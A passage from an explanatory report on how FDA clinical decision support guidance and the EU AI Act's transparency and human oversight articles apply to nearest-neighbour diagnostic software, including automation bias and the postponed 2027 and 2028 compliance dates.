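| Information about this patient | The neighbours, their matches and mismatches, the votes, and any missing test |

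The depression example suggests that physicians would also need access to the neighbours' records, since the suggestion is based on them. Where privacy rules prevent this, a program could show the coded findings and the test that confirmed each diagnosis. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the agency. The problem is harder for a program that uses a neural network's embedding, because its distances can't be split into clinical findings.

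The guidance warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant details first. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, its term for over-reliance on an automated suggestion. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third condition, and now considers urgency under the fourth.

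A program can meet the fourth condition even if no one reviews its advice. The law requires the software to enable an independent review, but a physician can still accept "dengue" without opening any records. Under the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests, but they don't have to show that physicians reject wrong suggestions, and physicians don't have to make a diagnosis first. Yet software that qualifies avoids the agency's device review largely because physicians are supposed to check its suggestions.

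### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, explaining the output does not exempt software from regulation. The AI Act treats diagnostic software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, and this includes programs that analyse images.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, input data. For a nearest-neighbour program, the instructions would cover the patients in the case base and the diseases missing from it.

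Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. This requires less than the ability to contest an answer, which Cálem and colleagues looked for, because a physician can override "dengue" without the program recording the disagreement or revising its set of neighbours. A pro-hoc display would fit the article's aims, but the article doesn't prescribe one.

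These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them, as the same legal publication reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most diagnostic programs would therefore have until August 2028.
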